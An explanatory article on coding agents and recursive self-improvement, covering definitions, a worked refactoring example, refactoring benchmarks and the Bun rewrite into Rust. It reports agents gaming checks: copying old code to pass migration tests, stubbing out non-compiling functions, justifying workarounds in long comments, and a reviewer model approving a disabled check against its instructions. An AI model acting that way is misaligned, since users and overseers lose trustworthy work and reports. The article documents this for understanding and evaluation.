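# Can a language model improve its own codebase? Coding assistance and recursive self-improvement in practice

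## What does it mean for a model to improve its own codebase?

Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can review, restructure and rewrite whole software projects on request, including the programs that run language models or train new ones. A model that edits such a program is in some sense working on itself. Since the 1960s, people have argued that a machine able to improve itself might then improve very fast. Whether that argument applies to today's coding tools depends on what changes when a model edits code.

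A language model takes in text and computes what text should follow, using a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. During training, a separate program feeds the model large quantities of text, compares its output with the desired output, and repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The developer then freezes the weights and puts the model into service.

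A model by itself only turns text into text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), an ordinary program that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model a request and a list of available tools. If the model responds with a command to open a file, the scaffold opens it and sends back the contents. The model then responds again, and the loop continues until a stopping rule ends the session. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" for a model inside such a loop, but not for a bare model that answers once. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an agent whose tools let it read and edit files, run commands and react to the results.

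A coding agent edits source code, which programmers can read. A model's weights are also stored in files, but as billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which to change to get better answers. The agent usually cannot reach its own weights anyway, because the model runs in a data centre while the agent edits files on the user's machine. It can, however, write and run a program that trains another model. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes trying this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. One general prompt was enough, and when he asked for improvements, the AI tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was small and far weaker than the AI that built it, and that AI's own weights did not change.

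Someone has to measure an edit before calling it an improvement. One way to measure it is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real open-source codebase (a project's source files, tests and build instructions) and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes models' scores on SWE-bench rising from low single digits to near the maximum within two years. When scores are that high, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates good models from better ones. Chen and colleagues' definition of self-improvement also depends on measurement, because "better" means whatever some evaluator scores as better.

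### Four kinds of codebase

"Its own codebase" can mean the scaffold, the product around the model, the training code, or the project a user has given it.

An edit to the scaffold might add a tool, rewrite the standing instructions or change how the agent checks its work. The model's weights stay the same, which limits how much a better scaffold can get out of the model. Still, the new version may handle the next request better, and that request may be to edit the scaffold again. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, since the agent can inspect and change everything in its scaffold. *Dalek* (2026) summarises an early case, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input while the model's weights stay unchanged.

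The product is the software that a company sells or runs around the model, including the website, the apps, and the interface through which other programs send requests. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of interface errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes make requests more likely to get a reply, but they don't improve the replies themselves. The product and the scaffold overlap when a company sells the scaffold, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

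Training code is the set of programs that produce a model's weights, including data preparation and the low-level routines for the chips. A successful edit can make training cheaper or faster, or make the resulting model better. Anthropic tests a small version of this skill with each release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The model that makes such an edit does not benefit from it, because its own training is over, so any benefit has to wait for a successor. Faster training code frees computing power, which the developer can use for a larger training run or more experiments, but it does not by itself produce a smarter model.

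Most coding requests are for projects unrelated to any of these, such as a shop's website or a laboratory's data analysis. In such cases, "its own codebase" just means the codebase the agent is working on. A good edit improves that project and may make the agent's next task there easier, since orderly code and thorough tests help whoever works on it next. But the benefit is limited to that project, so a user who asks Claude or Codex to restructure a program has not started any self-improvement.

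Code is also only one of the things that can change. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats better code and designs as the narrowest version of self-improvement and adds two other mechanisms. In the first, the outputs of one generation of models become training data for the next, while the design stays fixed. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, improved this way. In the second, many agents divide the labour, and specialisation frees resources for further growth.

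### Single, repeated and recursive improvement

Suppose a coding agent finishes 100 tasks a day and then works on its own scaffold in rounds. The numbers below are invented. In the single-improvement row, one edit raises output by 10% and there are no further gains. In the repeated-improvement row, every round adds another 10%. In the recursive-improvement row, the gain depends on how good the agent already is. It is 10% at 100 tasks a day, 11% at 110, and 20% at 200.

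| Improvement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Repeated, constant rate | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 259 |
| Recursive | 100 | 110 | 122 | 137 | 156 | 613 |

If x is the present level, repeated improvement multiplies x by 1.1 each time, while recursive improvement multiplies it by 1 + x/1000. Genewein and colleagues use the standard names for these patterns. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and growth whose rate rises with the quantity itself can be hyperbolic. Mathematically, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time, but they add that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve.

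After four rounds, the recursive agent is only about 6% ahead of the one that improves at a constant rate, and noise in a benchmark could easily hide that gap. A short record of steady gains therefore fits both patterns. After ten rounds, the recursive agent is more than twice as good.

Improvements may also get harder to find as a system gets better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this frontier hardness and separates it from the gain that a stronger AI brings to research. An agent might become a much better improver and still add only 10% each round because the easy improvements are gone. The growth curve alone would not show that the improvement was recursive.

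In robotics, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses "self-evolution" for systems that keep what they learn from experience, and reserves "recursive" for those that also revise the process by which they improve. On this view, it matters little whether the change is in weights, memory or code. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns the distinction into three questions: whether the system acts better, whether its new procedure teaches better, and whether the improved improver improves itself. To test the last, it proposes revising the improver once with the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen, on equal budgets. The knowledge has to make a difference, and the successor also has to outperform the improver that produced it. A rising benchmark score shows only that the system acts better.

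### Where the idea comes from and what the term now means

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

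Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes its human designers, and it does not require any program to rewrite its own code. Good also gives no reason why each new design should be as easy as the last. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the later, modern term "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who defined it in 2001 and 2007 as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks.

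Companies and researchers have since given the term several meanings. An Associated Press report from September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. Genewein and colleagues use the term broadly, for AI that helps with its own research and development, which leads to better AI that can help more. They think weak loops of this kind are "arguably already at play". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point to the Associated Press, saying that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

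Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". The same essay puts Claude's share of the company's newly merged code above 80%, which counts as recursive self-improvement under the broad definition but not under Anthropic's. It is harder to tell which definition OpenAI uses. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" and says that the company does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", but it never defines the abbreviation.

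Papers on software agents also use the term in a more modest sense. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that it now covers loops that improve something outside the model, such as prompts or tools, while the model stays frozen. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) instead uses "recursive self-design" for an agent that changes its own scaffold and starts the next round from the changed version. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process itself. Nearly all the papers in their survey study bounded self-refinement.

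This ambiguity gets in the way of practical work. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that was to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they had to settle what the term meant. They had to decide whether it applied if people still carried out some of the steps while AI made the whole process much faster, which Conitzer remarks already seems true today. They also had to decide whether it applied if people only supplied hardware or only approved each step.

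From here on, recursive self-improvement means a process in which an AI system helps to build a better system, which is then better at building the next. People may take part, because requiring full autonomy would leave no term for a feedback loop that was already speeding up AI development with people still involved. When no people take part, the process is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which is what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement. AI help alone does not meet the definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation does not demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a change to one component need not make a system better at research in general.

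### Which "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and argues that what a system can do depends on where one draws its boundary. The "self" could be the model's weights, its scaffold or the company that builds it. Improving the scaffold does not change the weights. Improving the training code produces a different model, and the model that wrote the code may soon be retired. When a company uses its own models to build new ones faster, the improved system is an organisation that includes people.

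Genewein and colleagues, writing some months before Salvaggio, use the word in a "purely structural" sense, meaning that the process refers back to itself, with no further philosophical meaning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes a similar choice and treats the whole system of AI research and development as the unit, possibly including human researchers. This keeps the term usable, but it would also cover a chip maker whose engineers design new chips on computers that contain its old ones. With a boundary that wide, finding a loop is not very informative, and it is more useful to know how much each turn of the loop adds to the next.

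Specifying which codebase is meant removes part of the confusion. If a model improves its scaffold, the "self" being improved is the agent, which can benefit immediately. If it improves training code, the self is a line of models, and only later models in the line can benefit. If it improves the product, the self is a business, and if it improves a user's project, there is no self-improvement. These distinctions don't settle whether gains in one codebase lead to gains in another, for instance whether a better scaffold leads to better training code and so to better weights. They also don't settle how much of the improvement comes from the people who choose the goals, or from extra chips the company bought in the meantime.

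The phrase "improve its own codebase" leaves open who judges the result. Salvaggio's deeper worry is that each improvement loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, and can be no better than that signal. Code suits such loops because tests can check much of it automatically. But the tests are part of the codebase, and an agent that is allowed to edit them can raise its score without improving the code.

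## What happens, step by step, when a model is asked to review and restructure a software project?

A user who asks a coding agent to restructure a project wants different code that does the same thing. Programmers call this refactoring. The agent can't try the old and new programs on every possible input, so it relies on tests, which are small programs that run part of the project on chosen inputs and check the results. Behavior the tests don't cover can change without anyone noticing, even if the agent doesn't edit the tests.

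Take a constructed example. When a coding agent runs a command, the command may print more text than the model can usefully read. The agent's scaffold therefore contains a function (a named piece of program) called `shorten`, which cuts the middle out of any output longer than 2,000 characters:

```python
def shorten(text):
    if len(text) > 2000:
        start = text[0:1000]
        end = text[len(text) - 1000:len(text)]
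        result = start + "\n[... output shortened ...]\n" + end
        return result
    else:
        return text
```

The function works, but it is clumsy. The limit and its half appear as bare numbers in three places, so a programmer who changes one has to remember the others. A user asks the agent to tidy it up, and the job goes through eight steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
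|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The user's instruction | A goal | The model picks a different goal from the user's |
| Find the code | The goal and a search tool | The relevant files | The search misses a file |
| Plan | The relevant files | A list of edits | The plan is too narrow or too broad |
| Record behaviour | The old code and sample inputs | Tests that the old code passes | The inputs leave something out |
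| Edit | The plan and the files | Changed files | A blanket replacement breaks other code |
| Run the tests | The changed files and the tests | Passes, failures and error messages | The model misreads a failure |
| Review | The differences between old and new code | Comments or approval | The reviewer overlooks a fault or gives way |
| Propose for merging | The change and a description of it | An updated codebase or a rejection | The change works, but the project's maintainers don't want it |

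Agents often go back a step, for instance from a failed test to another edit.

### The wording of the request

An agent asked to "make `shorten` faster and keep these tests passing" has a goal it can check. It can time the function before and after the change, run the tests, and stop when both results are good. If the request is only "improve this codebase", the model first has to choose what counts as better, which might mean faster, shorter, easier to read or more useful to the agent.

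*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 100 large refactorings that human developers had made in open-source projects, changing 92 files on average. Five agents received the original code and one of two versions of each task. One version described the refactoring in about 1,900 characters, while the other only named an area to improve, in about 38. The score is the share of automatic checks that the new code satisfies, where each check looks for a pattern that the human developer removed or introduced. If the project's tests no longer pass about as well as before, the score is zero.

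The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 69.6% when given the detailed description and 7.9% when given only the area to improve. Part of the drop is due to the measure, which is based on agreement with one developer's decision, when a different refactoring might have been just as good. But Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the agents' changes and found clear mistakes. In some cases the agent focused on a detail, such as a misspelt name, and ignored the wider problem. In others it added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements (the lines that load code from other files), or replaced text everywhere in the project and left the code broken.

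Even when a goal can be checked, someone has to check whether the change met it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' performance fixes, including some that real projects had accepted. Of 30 accepted fixes, 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain, while 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had made anything faster. Checking whether a model has sped up `shorten` therefore requires timing the function as well as testing it.

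For open-ended requests, a person or another model has to judge the result. Anthropic uses a second Claude to judge its coding sessions, and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026. The figure isn't comparable with the 7.9%, because a session can succeed without reproducing any particular developer's refactoring. It also comes too early to show whether the code will be easy to work on a year later.

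### Finding the code and planning the change

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a large codebase can be many times longer than that, so the agent searches for the code it needs. It looks for the word `shorten`, opens the files that contain it, and finds the function and the code that calls it. Suppose the scaffold's standing instructions also contain a line telling the model that long outputs have their middle cut out. The search would miss that line because it doesn't contain the word `shorten`. If the agent then changed which part of the output the function cuts, the line would no longer be true.

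*RefactorPlatform* (2026) calls this problem "structural blindness", meaning that an agent proposes a change but misses some of the places that need it. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was the main way agents failed. Its benchmark contains 170 refactorings from 70 projects, with an average of 11.5 files to change. The best of six models, again GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of them. A closer look at two of the other models showed that 90% of their changes touched no more than about 10 files, compared with about 20 for human developers. The agents often edited the central files correctly but stopped before updating the configuration, the test data and the other code that depended on them.

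Writing a plan before editing can help. When Thillen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 do this, its score on the vague requests rose from 7.9% to 15.1%. But planning also made the changes two to three times as large for three of the five agents, and larger changes can go wrong in more ways. The weakest agent, Qwen3, lost up to 23 percentage points on the tests after planning, while GPT-5.2 lost nothing. A good plan for `shorten` would be brief: name the limit once, compute the half from it, drop the unnecessary `else`, and keep both ends of the output.

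### Tests as the definition of unchanged behaviour

Before editing, a careful agent records what the program does now. It runs the old code on some inputs and writes tests that expect the same results. Suppose it writes this one:

```python
def test_shorten():
    assert shorten("ok") == "ok"
    result = shorten("x" * 5000)
    assert "[... output shortened ...]" in result
    assert len(result) < 2100
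```

The test checks that a short output comes back unchanged, and that 5,000 x's come back as fewer than 2,100 characters with the notice included. The agent then rewrites the function:

```python
LIMIT = 2000
NOTICE = "\n[... output shortened ...]\n"

def shorten(text):
    if len(text) <= LIMIT:
        return text
    half = LIMIT // 2
    return text[:half] + NOTICE + text[-half:]
```

This version returns exactly what the old one did, for every input. But an agent aiming for simpler code could also have replaced the last two lines with one:

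```python
    return text[:LIMIT] + NOTICE
```

The simpler version passes the test, since 2,000 characters plus the notice make 2,028. But it keeps only the beginning of the output, and when a command fails, the error message often comes at the end. An agent with this scaffold might run a project's tests, see 2,000 characters of successes, and never see the failure. The test misses the problem because its input is all x's, so the beginning and the end look the same. A test that used an input ending in "3 tests failed" and checked for those words in the result would have caught it.

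The damage may not show up in the session in which the agent makes the edit either, because the scaffold loaded the old version of `shorten` when it started and would normally keep using it until someone restarts the program. The agent would then be worse in the next session, even though the test suite passes.

A stricter test records the old function's output for many real inputs and requires the new function to match it exactly. This would reject the bad edit, but also a change that kept 500 characters from the start and 1,500 from the end, which might make the agent better at finding errors. A pure refactoring leaves the agent as capable as before and at most makes later edits easier. Improving the agent requires changing its behaviour, and tests recorded from the old version can't show whether such a change is an improvement. To find out, someone has to run the agent on real tasks with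 each version and compare the results.

Tests can also be too strict by accident. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) to check that specific change, so those tests may reject other correct solutions. The test for `shorten` has the same flaw, because it would fail a version whose notice said the same thing in different words.

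*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used recorded behaviour on a much larger scale. It gave agents 6 to 30 hours to move a whole project to a new programming language, application framework, platform or build system without changing its behaviour. The 20 projects included the database SQLite. It tested behaviour with 130,118 checks built from the recorded output of the original programs. Because the original project passes all of these checks, an agent that returns it unchanged passes them too. In 30 of 520 runs, the result passed every check even though the agent hadn't properly carried out the migration. Typical shortcuts included copying the old code into a file with a new extension, or wrapping it in a thin layer of the new language.

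To catch these cases, Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the old and new code and decide whether the migration had really happened. Two researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. In most of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter.

### Editing and reading the failures

How an agent edits code affects how much it breaks. Thillen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands indiscriminately, while GPT-5.2 made targeted edits one at a time. With the detailed requests, GPT-5.2 kept the tests passing in 76% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often, so more frequent testing doesn't explain the difference.

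After an edit, the agent runs the tests, and the scaffold returns any failures with their error messages. The model then has to work out whether the edit, the test or something else caused them. Shi and colleagues describe failing agents that repeatedly read some files, made an edit, saw the tests fail and undid the edit, without ever reaching the other files that needed changing. Failed attempts took noticeably more rounds than successful ones.

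Success also depends heavily on the scaffold. With a minimal scaffold, GPT-5.2 completed 21.8% of Shi and colleagues' refactorings, in an average of 25 steps. With OpenHands, which has richer tools for editing files and running commands, the same weights completed 41.2%, in an average of 115 steps. That gain was almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the six models under OpenHands, so changing the scaffold can matter about as much as changing the model. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse with OpenHands, falling from 26.5% to 19.4%.

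Passing nearly all the tests is much easier than passing all of them. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, 340 of the 520 runs completed the migration. Of those, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed every one. In one project, four models passed all but one of the 21,769 checks. The check they failed concerned the address of the home page, and the mistake would have broken every bookmark to the site.

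### Review and merging

Once the tests pass, a person or another model reviews the differences between the old and new code. A reviewer who read the bad version of `shorten` might notice that the end of the output was missing. A reviewing agent can also run both versions and look for an input that makes their outputs differ.

Hong and colleagues further tested the 88 migrations that were complete and had passed every check. They gave six more coding agents an hour each to find a difference in behaviour. The agents could reject a migration only by producing a test that passed on the original and failed on the new version. They produced such a test for 60 of the 88, in a median time of 17 minutes. One difference depended on an extra space in a request to a server, and another on whether a timestamp used a comma or a point.

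A run in this benchmark scores zero unless the migration is complete and every recorded check passes. A run that meets both conditions earns 40 points out of 100, plus 10 for each of the six reviewing agents that finds no difference. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 47.0 and 5 flawless migrations out of 20. Across all the models and settings, 28 of 520 runs were flawless. A team that can repair small faults afterwards may accept a much lower standard.

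Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes to its own codebase. To evaluate it, the company looked back at bugs that had got past the checks in place at the time and caused incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

Anthropic does not say how many incidents it examined or how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident and the reviewer flags 10 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless changes, engineers get about 100 false alarms along with the 10 real ones. If it flags 10%, they get about 1,000 and may stop reading the warnings. False alarms are a particular problem at Anthropic, where human code review is already a bottleneck. A retrospective test also can't show whether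 an engineer would have acted on the warning.

Reviewers can also give in to pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated software release in which Claude Opus 5.5 was instructed not to change the tests. The release owner wanted to disable a test that was blocking the release, and Claude refused because this would have switched off the whole test suite. The owner then proposed switching off only the failing check, and Claude approved. The check was faulty and no user would have been harmed, but the approval still violated Claude's instructions.

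In an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to merge a change. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared maintainers' decisions with the results of automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written bug fixes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so their decisions were noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

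The agents in METR's study had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post about a benchmark by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, provides some evidence on a later model. More than 20 maintainers helped Cognition set the standard for an acceptable change, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Because Cognition picked these tasks for their difficulty, the figure doesn't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed.

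Projects can reject code for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. Failed tests accounted for 18.1% of them. In another 4.9%, the agent made the changes reviewers had asked for, but the maintainers still rejected the fix. Some fixes were closed only because another pull request had already solved the problem.

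### Many changes in a row

An agent that keeps improving its own scaffold has to work with the results of its earlier edits, so a single refactoring is little evidence of how well it can do this.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 long maintenance tasks. Each task started from an old version of a real project and gave the agents up to 20 rounds to catch up with a later version, which the human developers had reached after an average of 233 days. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another wrote the code. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half.

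The study also compared the models' code with the human developers' code on the tasks the models solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on surface conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes into account how many different paths a program can follow. Newer models scored higher overall than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among those released in 2026.

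In that experiment, the agents inherited a structure that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and extend them as new requirements arrived, without knowing the later ones in advance. The 36 projects had 196 stages in total. None of the 15 models completed a project, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. A stage counts only if every test from the earlier stages still passes, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only each stage's new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

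The code also got worse as it grew. In 77% of the runs, a larger share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. This would happen to `shorten` if each edit added a special case for one more kind of output. The share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5% of the runs. Orlanski and colleagues found both problems in human projects too, but less often and to a smaller degree. When they told the agents to write clean code, the programs started out cleaner but deteriorated just as fast, and each stage cost about 12% more.

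## What have such requests produced on real projects?

The agents in those experiments worked without human help. On a real project, an engineer can notice that a run has gone wrong, change the instructions and start again. This happened several times when Claude translated a large program called Bun into another programming language. The public record of that project is unusually detailed.

### Rewriting Bun in Rust

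*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for testing and packaging them. Claude Code runs on Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, so he is writing about his employer's product.

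He wanted to stop a steady stream of memory bugs. A program has to release memory it no longer needs. If it releases memory too early, it can crash because another part of the program may still be using it. If it never releases it, its memory use keeps growing. In Zig, programmers write the clean-up code themselves at each place that needs it. Rust does much of the clean-up automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into a form the machine can run) rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

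Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for bug fixes or new features. He says he would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to stay with Zig.

The Rust version was to keep the Zig version's structure and behaviour, with any tidying left for later. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents then worked out how long the program needs each piece of data it stores and recorded this in a table. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest.

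For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library function to close a connection a moment later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault.

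At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared one copy of the project began running commands that set aside or discarded each other's changes. Sumner had Claude add a ban on those commands to the instructions. Later, he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, and they started replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones. These compiled, so they met the request as he had worded it. The agents also wrote long comments defending such workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He says the problem had stopped within a few hours.

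Both times, he changed the instructions and left the code to the agents. Most of his work during the 11 days was changing instructions, reading the agents' output, and comparing much of the Rust with the original Zig.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still did. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He did not delete or skip any tests, and he checked that they were running.

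| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Sumner starts the translation |
| 6 May | The compiler reports about 16,000 errors in the new code |
| 14 May | Every test passes, and Sumner merges the new version |
| 17 June | Anthropic ships a version of Claude Code that runs on it |
| 20 August | Bun's developers publish the first stable release in Rust |

Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*, notes that only days before the merge, Sumner had said there was a "very high" chance of throwing all the code away. The 11 days also exclude the 98 days between the merge and the stable release, when the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and began feeding randomly varied inputs to Bun around the clock to look for crashes.

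Sumner estimates that running the model until the merge would have cost a customer about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. This excludes his own time and the work after the merge.

### What improved and what broke

According to Sumner, the Rust version fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version still has. In one test, he built the same project 2,000 times in a single session. By the end, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. Web servers running on Bun handled 3 to 5% more requests per second. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler skips some of its checks. Bun needs these blocks mostly because it still relies on libraries written in other languages.

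Some of Bun's later gains have little to do with Rust. In *Bun 1.4*, the stable release announcement, jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. They attribute the drop to changes in how Bun manages memory and how often it looks for memory to free.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and the team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, the Zig version did some necessary work inside a sanity check. Zig runs such checks in every build, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of release builds, so the released Rust program skipped that work. Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had filled in, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. It reduced how many long file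 names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

The full test suite had passed with both faults in the code. Hong and colleagues' reviewing agents found hidden differences of the same kind.

More faults appeared after the stable release. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list over a dozen regressions in 1.4.0, including one that caused web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less to time out too early. Version 1.4.0 also added many new features, so it is unclear how many of these regressions came from the translation.

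Outside evidence confirms that the new version works in demanding use. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs next to their databases, had struggled with memory leaks in Bun and with connections that didn't recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version against the same failures, found that it "handled them perfectly", and launched a service on it. Prisma already knew about these faults, so its tests are weaker evidence about whether the Rust version has new ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a stable release, along with the names of 563 Rust source files.

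It is harder to confirm how much work the rewrite took. Anyone can check the dates and the number of changes in Bun's public repository, but for the cost and human effort they have to rely on Sumner's account. Other descriptions draw on the same post. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes it step by step and reports about 1,600 compiler errors, a tenth of Sumner's figure.

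Claude, working through Claude Code, had rewritten software that Claude Code depends on. The direct benefit to Claude Code was a faster start on Linux, where the median time fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed", and the change doesn't make Claude any better at the next edit. A coding agent can therefore improve the software it runs on without doing much to speed up the next improvement.

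### Asking for better code

Sumner's agents could compare their work with an existing program. An agent that is only told to make code better has no such reference.

The Decoder's *Repeated "write better code" prompts can make AI-generated code 100x faster* describes a small experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. The data scientist Max Woolf asked it to take a million random numbers, pick out those whose digits add up to 30 (such as 3999), and find the difference between the largest and the smallest. He then repeatedly asked it to "write better code". The code became 100 times faster than the first attempt, but it also gained unnecessary features typical of large corporate software. Speed was easy to measure, but the prompt didn't specify whether "better" meant faster or more elaborate, or when to stop.

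In *The highest quality codebase*, Gricha (2025) told a coding agent some 200 times to improve the quality of a whole project. An agent in such a loop can nearly always find another test, comment or layer of structure to add. Counting these additions won't show whether the program has become more useful, so someone has to use it, or try to change it, and compare the result with the original.

In the online discussion of Gricha's post, one programmer called Claude very good at specific analysis and terrible at open-ended problems. When asked for improvements, Claude had enthusiastically recommended a library that the programmer's team had already rejected. It explained the library's drawback in detail only after the programmer mentioned it.

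The complaint dates from December 2025. Anthropic says that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, reaching 76%. The earlier rate was therefore about 26%, so the programmer's experience may have been typical at the time and less so a few months later. But succeeding in a single session is much easier than making 200 useful changes in a row.

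KubeStellar Console, an open-source project, prepared for continuous AI contributions by building up its checks. In CNCF (2026), the maintainer describes starting with a file of standing instructions that recorded the corrections they kept making. Four months later, the project had 32 nightly test suites, and its tests covered 91% of the code. Over 82 days, it accepted around 81% of proposed changes, and a bug report typically led to a merged fix in about half an hour. The maintainer attributes the improvement to the measurements built into the project and says none of it came from a better model.

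The project had no comparison group, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. The 91% is also limited because, as the `shorten` example showed, a test can run a line of code and still pass when that line now does the wrong thing.

### Coding agents that help to write themselves

Developers of coding agents use them on the agents' own source code. This is everyday scaffold editing, in which people choose what to change.

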